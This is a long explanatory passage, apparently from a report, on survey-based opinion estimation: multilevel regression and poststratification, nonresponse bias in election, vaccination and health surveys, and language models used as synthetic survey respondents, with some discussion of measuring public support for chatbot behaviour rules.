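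The two features often go together, so Buttice and Highton separated them in a simulation with 50 states and samples of 1,500. They set each feature to a low or high value from the range they had found in real surveys. The last column of the table gives their results in approximate percentage points. The conversion uses the standard deviations between states that the settings imply, about 2.2 points for small differences and 10 for large ones.

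| State predictors | Differences between states | Correlation with true opinion | Average error, in standard deviations of state opinion | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 0.17 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 | 0.62 | 6 |
| Strong | Small | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 | 0.42 | 4 |

Judged by correlation, the usual standard, MRP did worst in the first row and best in the last, but its errors in points were about twice as large in the last row. The first row's estimates barely distinguished between states, but the states were so similar that giving them all nearly the same figure caused little error. The last row's estimates are therefore more useful for finding which states support a policy most, while the first row's are better if a researcher only needs each state's support to within 3 points.

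The error ranges did not reliably show how far off the estimates could be. Buttice and Highton calculated a 90 percent range for each state, which should contain the true figure in nine samples out of ten. In the simulation with the highest correlations, the ranges contained the true figure only 79 percent of the time on average, and only 28 percent of states had a rate between 85 and 95 percent.

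Lax and Phillips replied in *Mister P* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stressing that MRP needs a good model. Buttice and Highton also wanted researchers to choose predictors to suit each question. It is harder to know when a model is good enough. In a follow-up post, Buttice and Highton (2013) repeated that estimates from a single national sample are difficult to judge without knowing the true values. The sample is too small to show how much states really differ or how well the predictors explain those differences, so researchers have to argue from other knowledge that the predictors should work.

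### Questions about AI behavior

Some questions about AI are extensions of old cultural disputes. Religion and past votes can probably predict how people divide over whether a chatbot should take a side on abortion or how it should talk about gender. Other questions concern only the chatbot, such as how bluntly it should correct a user's mistake or whether it should admit uncertainty. No census variable or election result has an established connection with opinions on these, and there is no obvious reason for states to differ much on them. These questions probably belong in the first row of the table.

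That would matter less for some decisions than for others. The consultation run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project selected statements with high agreement in both of its opinion groups. If 90 percent of one group and 88 percent of an equally large second group agree with a statement, the difference between the groups accounts for only about 0.1 percent of the variation in answers. It would be very hard to identify the group with higher agreement from a model's estimates, but the estimates could still be accurate enough to show that the statement has broad support, provided that the people who answered resemble those who did not.

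The same model would be little help in finding a region or group that objects. If one small group strongly opposes a rule that everyone else accepts, the overall differences between groups are still small, and the model needs a predictor that singles out that group to find it. The consultation's opinion groups pose another difficulty because no census counts their members. These groups differ a great deal by construction, since Huang and colleagues defined them by how participants voted.

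### Health estimates for counties and neighborhoods

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses MRP to estimate the prevalence of illnesses and health habits in small areas. Its 500 Cities project covered 27 measures in the 500 largest US cities and their census tracts, and has since grown into a nationwide program called PLACES. The method is the same as for opinions, although the survey answers are reports about health. Some areas have run their own large surveys with the same questions, and comparing the estimates with those results is a more independent check than splitting one survey in two.

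*Comparison of Methods for Estimating Prevalence of Chronic Diseases and Health Behaviors* (Wang, Holt and colleagues, 2017) describes how the city estimates are made. The data come from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a yearly telephone survey by state health departments, which had about 484,000 usable respondents in 2013. For each health measure, a multilevel regression makes predictions from a person's age, sex, race or ethnicity and education, the poverty rate in the person's county, and separate effects for each state and county. The CDC then applies the predictions to census counts for individual blocks and adds up the block results for each tract or city. The census doesn't publish education by age, sex and race for such small areas, so the researchers fill it in by simulation.

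In *Validation of Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Methodology for Small Area Estimation*, Zhang, Holt and colleagues (2015) compared 2011 estimates from an earlier version of the method with a Missouri state survey from the same year. The state survey interviewed about 52,000 people, with about 400 in most of the 115 counties, while the national survey had a median of only 27 respondents per Missouri county. Across the counties, the correlation between the estimates and the state survey's results was 0.69 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), 0.51 for diabetes, 0.40 for smoking, and 0.28 for both obesity and lack of health insurance.

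Part of the disagreement was sampling error in the Missouri survey. With 400 respondents and an obesity rate of 30 percent, a county's survey estimate is typically off by about 2.3 points. If true county rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, even a perfect model's estimates would correlate with the survey's at only about 0.8. Sampling error alone would lower the correlation to 0.28 only if that standard deviation were less than 1 point, so the model probably missed real differences between counties too.

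The result for health insurance was very different nationally. Zhang and colleagues compared the same model's estimates with a Census Bureau survey in 811 counties with at least 65,000 people, and the correlation was 0.85. The national comparison includes differences between states, which the model can estimate from thousands of respondents in each state. Within Missouri, it had to distinguish between counties that share a state effect, most of which had a few dozen respondents each. The larger counties in the national comparison also had better data. The correlation therefore depends on the areas tested as well as the method, and a high national correlation does not guarantee a high one among the counties of a single state.

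Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in Boston, where a local survey had interviewed more than 7,300 people. Citywide, the model and the survey agreed closely on six of ten measures, including diabetes, at 7.8 percent in the model and 7.9 in the survey. The largest discrepancy was in frequent mental distress, at 13.5 percent in the model and 10.4 in the survey. The model's estimates were also too high for obesity and frequent physical distress and too low for binge drinking.

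Across 15 neighborhoods, the correlations between the modeled estimates and the local survey results were 0.89 for both diabetes and high blood pressure. These conditions become much more common with age, and the census records where older people live. The correlations were weak for smoking (0.30), mental distress (0.31) and asthma (0.33). Agreement also tended to be worse in smaller neighborhoods, where the local survey had fewer respondents and wasn't designed to be representative. Wang and colleagues warn that the model can't capture the effect of a local health campaign. If one neighborhood had halved its smoking rate, an estimate based on age, education and county poverty would not reflect the change.

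### Right pattern, wrong level

For smoking in Boston, the model's citywide estimate was almost exactly right, at 18.9 percent compared with 18.7 in the survey, but its neighborhood estimates had little relation to the survey's. Frequent physical distress had the opposite problem. The model's neighborhood estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the survey's, but they averaged 11.3 percent, while the survey's averaged 9.1. A health department would have done quite well using the distress estimates to choose which neighborhoods to help first, but if it had also used them to budget for the number of people affected, it would have planned for about a quarter too many.

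Correlation allows this because it ignores the level and spread of the estimates. Adding 10 points to every estimate, or halving every estimate's distance from the average, leaves the correlation unchanged. The mean squared error across areas includes both:

mean squared error = (m̂ − m)² + ŝ² + s² − 2rŝs

Here m̂ and m are the averages of the estimates and the true figures, ŝ and s are their standard deviations across areas, and r is the correlation. Even when r is 1, the error is zero only if the averages and standard deviations also match. Suppose true support for a rule is 40, 50 and 60 percent in three regions, and a model's estimates are 58, 60 and 62 percent. The correlation is 1, but the errors are 18, 10 and 2 points. If the rule needs majority support in every region, it would pass based on the estimates, even though only 40 percent of people in the first region support it.

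Modeled estimates in these studies often vary too little from place to place, as expected with partial pooling. In Missouri, the range of the model's county estimates was less than half that of the local survey. In Boston, the share of adults who got no exercise in their free time ranged across neighborhoods from 10 to 35 percent in the survey and from 21 to 27 percent in the model. Sampling error exaggerates the survey's range, so the true range was probably between the two.

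Political scientists often judge these estimates by correlation because they use them to study whether politicians respond to public opinion, which depends mostly on the states' relative positions. An absolute standard, such as 85 percent agreement in every group, requires an accurate estimate of the level of agreement in each group. Caughey and Warshaw (2019), who question the common description of MRP as a gold standard, point out that direct estimates can be preferable where avoiding bias matters most.

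### Later improvements

When researchers know an area's true total on a related question, they can use it to correct the model's estimate of the level of opinion there. Marbach lists several recent methods that adjust a model's predictions to match known figures such as vote shares. This works for questions closely related to voting. There is usually no such total for a rule about chatbots, and a vote share is useful only if opinion on the rule is correlated with party.

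Broniecki, Leemann and Wüest (2022) developed autoMrP, which uses several machine-learning methods to choose and combine area-level predictors, giving more weight to the methods that better predict answers left out of the fitting. On 89 US survey questions, it outperformed a standard MRP model with predictors chosen from earlier research. Its advantage over a more elaborate multilevel model is less clear, since Goplerud (2024) found that multilevel models with many interactions performed comparably to machine learning. Automatic selection can also choose only among the predictors it is given, so it cannot find a useful one if none is related to what people think about a chatbot's manners.

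Goplerud and Auslen's 2025 method, multivariate MRP, predicts the answers to several questions jointly. For example, it can estimate what share of an area's people are Democrats who support a policy, and from that what the area's Democrats think, even though the census doesn't count Democrats. They reported that adding each area's earlier party identification improved the estimates considerably, which fits the finding that area-level information matters most.

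Marbach's bounds, published in October 2026, address missing population tables rather than weak predictors. In the Swiss test, adding party identification to the model, using election results for the size of each party, clearly improved accuracy in three of four referendums. The ranges became much wider when Marbach added interactions between party and the other traits. In a second test, on support for same-sex marriage in 174 US state senate districts, adding age did not meaningfully improve accuracy, because age predicts opinion there far less well than party did in Switzerland.

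The true figure may fall outside the bounds because the model's predictions for the cells may be wrong. A narrow range is not evidence that those predictions are right.

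## Why election and health estimates went wrong despite large amounts of data

Weighting, poststratification and MRP all assume that, within a cell, the people who answered a survey have the same opinions on average as the people who did not. If young men in Ohio who answer polls like a candidate more than young men in Ohio who ignore them, the estimate for that cell will be too high no matter how many of them answer. Tests that split one survey into a sample and a ground truth can't detect this error, because both parts come from people who answered. Elections and official health records also include people who don't answer surveys, and comparisons with them have revealed some very large errors.

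### How a small correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between the average of the collected answers and the average for the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey (1 for people who did, 0 for people who didn't) and holding the opinion (1 or 0). It follows from the definition of an average that the average among respondents differs from the population average by the covariance of answering and opinion, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviation of answering, √(f(1 − f)), times the standard deviation of opinion, σ, which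 gives the formula. The formula holds however people came to answer, as long as their recorded answers are true.

Suppose 250,000 people out of 250 million adults answer an evenly split question, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.001, √(0.999/0.001) is 31.6, and the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079. The survey estimate would be 57.9 percent support when the true figure is 50. A pollster who treated the sample as random would report a margin of error of 0.2 points, but the actual error is typical of a random sample of 40 people.

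A correlation (ρ) of 0.005 here means that 116 of every 100,000 supporters answered, compared with 84 of every 100,000 opponents, so supporters were 38 percent more likely to take part. The correlation is small despite this gap because almost nobody in either group answered. In a random sample of any size, ρ would typically be around 1/√N, where N is the population size, or about 0.00006 in this case.

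Surveying more people may not reduce the error. Quadrupling the survey to a million people would halve the error if ρ stayed at 0.005. But if supporters remained 38 percent more likely to answer, ρ would double to 0.01 and the larger survey would still find 57.9 percent support. The margin of error would shrink to 0.1 points, so the same wrong estimate would look more trustworthy.

### What adjustment by cell can remove

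The covariance between answering and opinion has two parts:

Cov(R, Y) = Σ Wⱼ(fⱼ − f)(θⱼ − θ) + Σ Wⱼ Covⱼ(R, Y)

R is whether a person answers, and Y is the person's opinion. Wⱼ is cell j's share of the population, fⱼ is the share of people in the cell who answered, θⱼ is true support in the cell, and θ is true support overall. The first sum is large when people in cells with unusual opinions answer at unusual rates. The second sum measures the link between answering and opinion within cells. Weighting each cell by its true size removes the first sum and leaves the error from the second.

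The table divides the 8-point error in this way, using only education to define the cells.

| | Share of population | Share of respondents | True support | Support among respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| No degree | 60% | 40% | 42% | 46% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 58% |

Weighting the two groups by their population shares gives 0.4 × 66 + 0.6 × 46 = 54 percent. The adjustment removes the 4 points that came from having too many graduates. The other 4 points remain because supporters were more likely to answer, whether or not they had a degree.

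Partial pooling cannot detect this remaining error because both groups are too high by the same amount, so the multilevel model estimates higher overall support. Adding a new trait can help if it explains why supporters answer more often. For example, if supporters mostly belong to one party whose members like surveys, dividing the cells by party lets weighting remove the remaining error, provided that the population table includes party.

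Very unequal weights also magnify the error from any remaining correlation, because Meng's formula for weighted averages replaces 1 − f with 1 − f + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Meng thinks weights are unlikely to reduce ρ to the level of a random sample, because pollsters don't know each person's probability of answering.

### Forecasts from very skewed samples

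A sample can differ greatly from the electorate and still give good estimates if the cells are defined by the right traits. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analyzed a poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. It collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people, of whom 93 percent were men and 65 percent were under 30, compared with 47 percent and 19 percent of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

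The researchers ran MRP with 176,256 cells, defined by party identification, political ideology and 2008 vote as well as sex, race, age, education and state. The day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's national share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points, and their state estimates were off by an average of 2.5. Women aged 65 and over were rare on Xbox, but the estimate of Obama's support among them was 49.5 percent, close to the 48.5 percent in the exit poll, a survey of people leaving polling stations.

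Adjusting for political traits probably accounts for much of the Xbox estimates' accuracy. The estimates matched the exit poll almost exactly for White Democrats and female Republicans, whose party nearly determines their vote. They overstated Obama's support by 7 points among White moderates and 5 among White independents. The exit poll has its own errors, but this pattern is what one would expect if people within those less partisan groups differed in their willingness to answer.

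Including party also changed the apparent course of the campaign. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party affiliation and found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates. Suppose the parties are equal in size and 95 percent of each supports its own candidate. If a bad debate discourages Democrats from responding and they fall from 50 to 46 percent of respondents, their candidate drops from 50 to 46.4 percent in the poll, although nobody has changed their mind.

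The Xbox method used population counts from the 2008 exit poll, so its 2012 estimates depended on the electorate's makeup staying the same. That worked in 2012, but it would have caused errors in a year when different people turned out.

Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, went further and used people who had not answered a poll. They gave the language model GPT-3.5 the profile and ten recent posts of each of 4,453 Twitter users who had mentioned Joe Biden or Donald Trump before the 2020 election. The model predicted each user's age, sex, education, income, past vote and current choice. MRP then turned these predictions into state estimates.

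Cerina and Duch expected a candidate's supporters to be overrepresented on Twitter even within cells. To correct for this, they divided supporters' chance of being in the sample by everyone else's and subtracted the logarithm of that ratio from the model's overall level. In the 8-point example, 57.9 percent support is 0.32 in log-odds, and supporters were 1.38 times as likely to answer. The logarithm of 1.38 is also 0.32, so the corrected level is 0, or 50 percent. But calculating the ratio requires already knowing national support, which Cerina and Duch took from averages published by FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls. Twitter could therefore help estimate differences between states, but the national level came largely from ordinary polling.

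The Twitter-based state estimates of the margin between the candidates had a typical error of 6 points and overstated Biden's margin by an average of 5. FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts had a typical error of 5 points and overstated his margin by 4. The ranges given with the Twitter estimates should have contained the true margin 90 percent of the time but did so in about 65 percent of states. Estimates from a larger sample of 29,276 users, with less text about each, had an average bias of 9 points, and their ranges contained the true margin in only 14 percent of states.

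This is a respectable result for such a cheap sample. The correlation between estimated and actual margins was 0.99, but a high correlation was easy to get because states voted much as they had four years earlier. Adding the true national change since 2016 to each state's 2016 result gives the same correlation and a typical error of only 3 points. GPT-3.5 was also trained on text written up to September 2021, after the election, and Cerina and Duch acknowledge that information about the result may have influenced its output.

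### US presidential elections from 2016 to 2024

*Non-Representative Surveys* (Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild, 2017) describes a large, correlated error in the 2016 state forecasts for several pivotal states. *Voting patterns in 2016* (Trangucci, Ali and colleagues, 2018) shows that Trump did better than his poll-based forecast in most states, especially those Romney had won in 2012.

The 2016 election polls were wrong for several reasons. In 2017, the American Association for Public Opinion Research reviewed them and found evidence of real late change in voters' preferences. Voters in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Florida who decided in the last week favored Trump by wide margins. The review also found that many state polls included too many college graduates, who leaned toward Hillary Clinton, and did not weight by education. Both errors could have occurred even if Trump supporters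 were as willing as similar people to answer polls.

Meng's estimate of ρ for 2016 suggests that Trump supporters were slightly less willing to respond to surveys. In the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large national survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Trump was about −0.005. Meng guessed that all the polls conducted during the campaign might together have reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If ρ were the same for those polls, their combined answers would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters. This comparison uses unweighted answers and assumes that ρ from one survey applies to a much larger collection, so it does not measure the error of published polls, which pollsters had weighted.

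By 2020 many pollsters had begun weighting by education, but the error persisted. The association's review of that year found that state polls had overstated Biden's margin by an average of 4.3 points. Neither voters deciding late nor a lack of education weighting could explain the error. The reviewers suspected that the people who answered differed from those who did not, perhaps even within each party, but could not prove it from the polls. Weighting by party would not have corrected for a difference between Republicans who answer polls and those who don't.

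*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines nonresponse and turnout in the 2024 survey of the renamed Cooperative Election Study, which had 60,000 respondents. The polling company YouGov built the sample by drawing adults from a census survey and matching each to the most similar member of its own panel. This matching makes much of the same correction as adjustment by cell, but the unweighted sample's typical error for Trump's state vote shares was still 13 points, nearly all of it from underestimation. The correlation ρ averaged −0.0044.

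Some respondents did not vote, which lowers both candidates' shares of the sample. Even when Chooi counted only respondents confirmed as voters in public records, the typical error for Trump was 12 points, so turnout was not the main problem. For Kamala Harris, ρ was near zero among all respondents and became positive after adjusting for turnout. This is probably because her supporters answered at too high a rate, which offset the effect of including nonvoters.

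Larger state samples were no more accurate. Texas had 4,222 respondents and Wyoming had 88, but for estimating Trump's share, their samples were only as accurate as random samples of 19 and 17 people. Pollsters would normally weight such samples before publishing results. An average of 25 national polls put Harris 1.6 points ahead, but Trump won by 1.5, so the published average missed the margin by about 3 points.

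Chooi also corrected the 2024 estimates with the average ρ from 2016, which reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5. The correction uses a past election to measure a difference that the survey alone can't show. It worked because Trump's supporters were underrepresented to a similar degree in both years, which nobody could have been sure of before the votes were counted.

### Seat forecasts in Britain and Australia

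British elections are a demanding test for MRP because the winner depends on 650 separate contests, most of which have few respondents in any poll. A forecaster estimates each party's vote in every constituency and counts the seats where it leads, or adds up its chances of winning. YouGov's final MRP forecasts compare with the results as follows:

| Election | Party | Forecast seats | Actual seats |
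|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 2017 | Conservative | 302 | 317 |
| | Labour | 269 | 262 |
| Britain 2019 | Conservative | 339 | 365 |
| | Labour | 231 | 202 |
| Britain 2024 | Conservative | 102 | 121 |
| | Labour | 431 | 411 |
| Australia 2025 | Labor | 84 | 94 |
| | Liberal–National Coalition | 47 | 43 |

The 2017 forecast made the method famous. It correctly showed the Conservatives short of the 326 seats needed for a majority, when most polls pointed to a comfortable win. Much of the difference came from assumptions about turnout. Several pollsters had lowered their estimates of Labour's support because they assumed turnout among young people would be low, and this turned fairly good measurements of opinion into bad forecasts.

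In 2019 YouGov predicted the right winner but a majority of 28 seats instead of 80. It put the Conservatives 9 points ahead in votes, and they won by about 12. An error of 3 points in the lead is ordinary for a poll, but this one extended across the whole country, so the forecast got many close seats wrong in the same direction. The forecast came out two days before the vote, so we cannot tell from the seat totals alone whether the error came from a late swing or from nonresponse.

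The 2024 forecast had a larger error in votes and a smaller one in seats. YouGov estimated a Labour lead of 17 points when the real lead was about 10, but its seat total for Labour was only 20 too high. MRP forecasts that year depended heavily on model specification. In the final days, they ranged from 64 Conservative seats (Survation) to 126 (More in Common). Conservative support was collapsing, and it fell most where it had been highest. A model that pulls constituency estimates too strongly toward the national pattern gets such places wrong, and each company handled this problem differently.

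In Australia in 2025, YouGov again predicted the right winner but underestimated the size of the victory, as most Australian polls did. Seat totals understate polling error when mistakes in individual seats offset one another, and exaggerate it when an error pushes every close seat the same way.

### Vaccination surveys

Vaccination is a cleaner test of survey accuracy than an election because there is no turnout to predict and people don't change their minds between the survey and the count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates from three surveys with the CDC's count of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

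| Survey | Respondents | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4 points |

In April the Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would. The CDC figure fell within the Axios-Ipsos survey's margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. But two of the three other small surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure, so small surveys are not automatically better.

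The Facebook survey had far too many graduates and did not weight by education, but this accounts for only roughly 3 points of what was an 11-point error in late March. In the Household Pulse survey at that time, 39 percent of adults with no more than a high school education said they had been vaccinated, compared with 67 percent of those with postgraduate degrees. Applying the Household Pulse rates to the Facebook sample's mix of education levels gives about 50 percent vaccinated, and applying them to the true mix gives about 46.5 percent. The Household Pulse survey did weight by education and race, and it still ended up 14 points too high.

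Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos invites people by mail from a list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to those without them. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, its estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, disputed some of the conclusions in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overstated vaccination but argued that it was designed to compare places and detect changes. By early May, its ranking of states had a Kendall correlation of about 0.8 with the CDC's, so it put about 90 percent of pairs of states in the right order. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank states as accurately. The survey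 was therefore quite valuable for deciding which states needed help, even though it was nearly worthless for estimating the national rate.

They also showed how the error could grow even if nobody's willingness to answer changed. Suppose half of adults belong to a group that is half as likely to be vaccinated as everyone else and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. If v is the vaccination rate in the other half, the true national rate is 0.75v and the survey estimate is 0.9v. The error is 3 points when v is 20 percent and 12 points when v is 80 percent. The estimate rises when vaccination does, but 20 percent faster. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys overstated the pace of vaccination.

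Some of the error may come from false answers rather than from people missing from the samples. The two large surveys asked directly whether respondents had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one option. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that the Axios-Ipsos wording may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated, though they had no experiment to test this. Meng's formula cannot distinguish false answers from nonresponse when only the total error is known, and weighting by cell does not correct false answers.

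Other countries had similar problems. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024), the Facebook survey was off by an average of 37 points, while a survey about a tenth of its size was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) covers 34 German surveys with a median error of 9.8 points. Of these, 24 significantly overstated vaccination and 5 significantly understated it. Averaging such surveys would reduce random error but not the overstatement most of them shared.

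### Google Flu Trends

A model can also go wrong when the behavior it relies on changes. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness from how often people searched for certain terms. Google had fitted the model to several years of CDC records and had an enormous amount of search data. Bradley and colleagues note that in February 2013 its estimate was more than twice the CDC's.

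Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They thought the most likely reason was that Google had changed what people searched for by changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches. A healthy person's click on a suggested flu search counted as a sign of illness. Projecting forward from CDC figures that were a few weeks old would have been more accurate.

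Regular comparison with new CDC data could have corrected this error, but more searches could not, because the model was wrong about how searching related to being ill. Models of opinion about AI may be especially likely to go out of date in the same way. For example, a model that learned in early 2023 how age predicted attitudes to chatbots would reflect a public in which many Americans had yet to hear of ChatGPT.

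### Errors that groups share

Sampling error is largely independent from one group to the next, so averaging many groups shrinks it. Nonresponse, a wrong turnout assumption or a late swing can push the estimates for every group in the same direction, and averaging does not reduce this shared error.

Suppose a forecast's error in each of 50 equally large states has a shared part, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a part specific to the state, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The typical error in one state is √(9 + 16) = 5 points. The typical error in the national average is √(9 + 16/50) = 3.1 points, almost all of it from the shared part. With 500 states, it would be 3.0 points.

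Treating polling errors in different states as independent makes a forecast far too confident. If a candidate leads by 3 points in each of three states and the typical error is 5 points, the candidate would lose all three about 2 percent of the time if the errors were independent. Accounting for the part of the error that the states share raises this to about 6 percent. If they shared the whole error, it would be 27 percent.

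Comparisons between groups can be accurate even when the figures for each group are wrong, because an error shared by both groups cancels when one figure is subtracted from the other. This is why the Facebook survey could rank states well while overstating vaccination in nearly all of them.

A shared error matters more when a rule has to reach a fixed level of support, such as the 0.72 cutoff in Anthropic's consultation. Suppose 82 percent of each of two opinion groups truly agrees with a rule. The score is the product of the two rates, 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67, so the rule should fail. If people who distrust AI companies are less willing to take part in both groups, measured agreement might be 5 points too high in each. The score is then 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76, and the rule passes. If agreement were instead measured 5 points too high in one group and 5 points too low in the other, the score would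 be 0.87 × 0.77 = 0.67, and the rule would still fail.

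## How language models predict opinions, and where they misstate groups

Weighting and MRP need people who answered the question, and their estimates go wrong when those people differ from everyone else. A language model can produce an answer to any question for any person, including people who never take surveys. Its training text contains a great deal about which opinions go with which kinds of people, so a researcher can describe someone and ask the model how that person would answer. A language model used this way is called a synthetic respondent. The selection problem remains, because the people who write online are not a random sample either.

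*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. It gave GPT-3 short self-descriptions based on real participants in US election surveys, and the predicted votes were close to those of the matching groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with the public on 1,498 survey questions and found large mismatches with some groups, including older and widowed people. These mismatches persisted when the prompt named the group to imitate. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's averages were accurate, but its answers varied too little and the links between people's traits and their opinions were often wrong. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later.

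### Describing a person in a prompt

The researcher starts with a profile of a person, such as a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina who has a high school diploma and considers himself an Independent. The researcher gives a language model this profile, a survey question with its answer options, and an instruction to answer as this person. The model either picks an option or outputs the probability that the person would choose each one. After repeating this for perhaps a thousand profiles that together resemble the population, the researcher weights and averages the answers as in an ordinary survey.

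Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has tested several versions. In the first, which Morris (2025) reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, the company described 1,500 of its own respondents to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model's estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was off by about 4 points. Other models did worse, and FlowingData (2025) quotes errors of 4 to 23 points on the questions about Trump and voting for Congress. On a less familiar question, about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes, GPT-4o-mini put the wrong side ahead.

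In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) review this test and two later ones, and add a fourth. In the third, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology, and its estimates for the answer options were off by an average of 14.5 points. In the fourth, they tried to build the best synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records and filled in each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, financial situation and news habits using regression models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews. GPT-5.4 then reasoned through each profile and gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions.

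The average error fell to 6.6 points. The estimates were off by only 1.8 points on voting for Congress and 2.1 on Trump's approval, which is close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would achieve. They were off by 11 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about a US strike in Venezuela that took place after the model's training. Morris and colleagues explain the pattern by partisanship: party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval, and far less of the variation on the other questions. The accurate estimates are therefore for questions that pollsters already ask all the time. Even there, synthetic polls have yet to show an advantage. In 14 Senate races in 2026, their typical error in the margin was 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages, according to Verasight's *Did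 Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

Questions about a chatbot's manners are more like the zoning question than like presidential approval.

### Training on past surveys

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, combined a language model with the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972. They used yes-or-no versions of the answers 68,846 people gave to 3,699 questions. Most of the possible answers are missing, because each person answered only a fraction of the questions and most questions appeared in only one or two years.

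Kim and Lee use a language model, Alpaca-7B, to convert the wording of each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. Each respondent and each survey year also gets a list of 50 numbers, which are random at first. A small network combines the lists for a question, a person and a year into the probability that the person says yes. Training adjusts the network and the lists for people and years until the probabilities fit the survey answers. As a result, people who answer alike end up with similar lists. The language model stays fixed, so this is a light form of fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on new data. To estimate public opinion, Kim and Lee average the individual predictions using survey weights.

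They tested the method by hiding answers in three ways. The AUC in the table is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen yes answer above a randomly chosen no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Hidden answers | AUC | Population estimates within 5 points of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered individual answers | 0.87 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.86 | 73.6% |
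| All answers to a question in every year | 0.70 | 17.5% |

The language model contributed little to predicting scattered missing answers, which resemble the blanks in a consultation's vote table. Matrix factorization, an older method that uses only patterns in the table of answers, not the wording of the questions, scored 0.86.

The second row shows the most impressive result. Matrix factorization scored only 0.81 there. Kim and Lee also compared their model with other organizations' polls in 624 cases where the other organization had asked a question in a year when the General Social Survey had not. The model's estimates differed from those polls by an average of 12.0 points, close to the 11.2-point average difference between the surveys' own results when both asked the same question in the same year. For the years before the General Social Survey began asking regularly about same-sex marriage,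 the model's estimates of support follow the rise that other polls recorded from 1992. For questions with a longer record, fitting a trend to each question's past results was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 3.0 points against the model's 3.8. However, fitting a trend requires at least two years of answers, while the model also did well with one.

Predictions for new questions were much worse. The model came within 5 points of the true percentage on 17.5 percent of them. Guessing 50 percent every time would do so on 10 percent, if the true percentages were spread evenly between 0 and 100. Information about the person did not make up for the lack of answers to the question. When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' numbers in the second test, so that the model used the wrong person's beliefs, the AUC fell to 0.72, still slightly above the 0.70 for a new question with the right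 person's beliefs. Alpaca-7B is a small model from 2023, but GPT-4o, prompted with a person's traits and ten related answers, did about equally well on new questions.

In all three tests, the model was less accurate for racial minorities than for White respondents, for people with little education or income than for those with more, and for Independents than for strong partisans. The gaps were small. In the second test, the AUC for people with a graduate degree was 0.028 higher than for people who had not finished high school.

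### Digital twins

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from detailed data about one real person. The researcher puts the person's earlier answers into the prompt and asks the model to predict their answer to another question. The method is easy to test because the real person can answer the same question.

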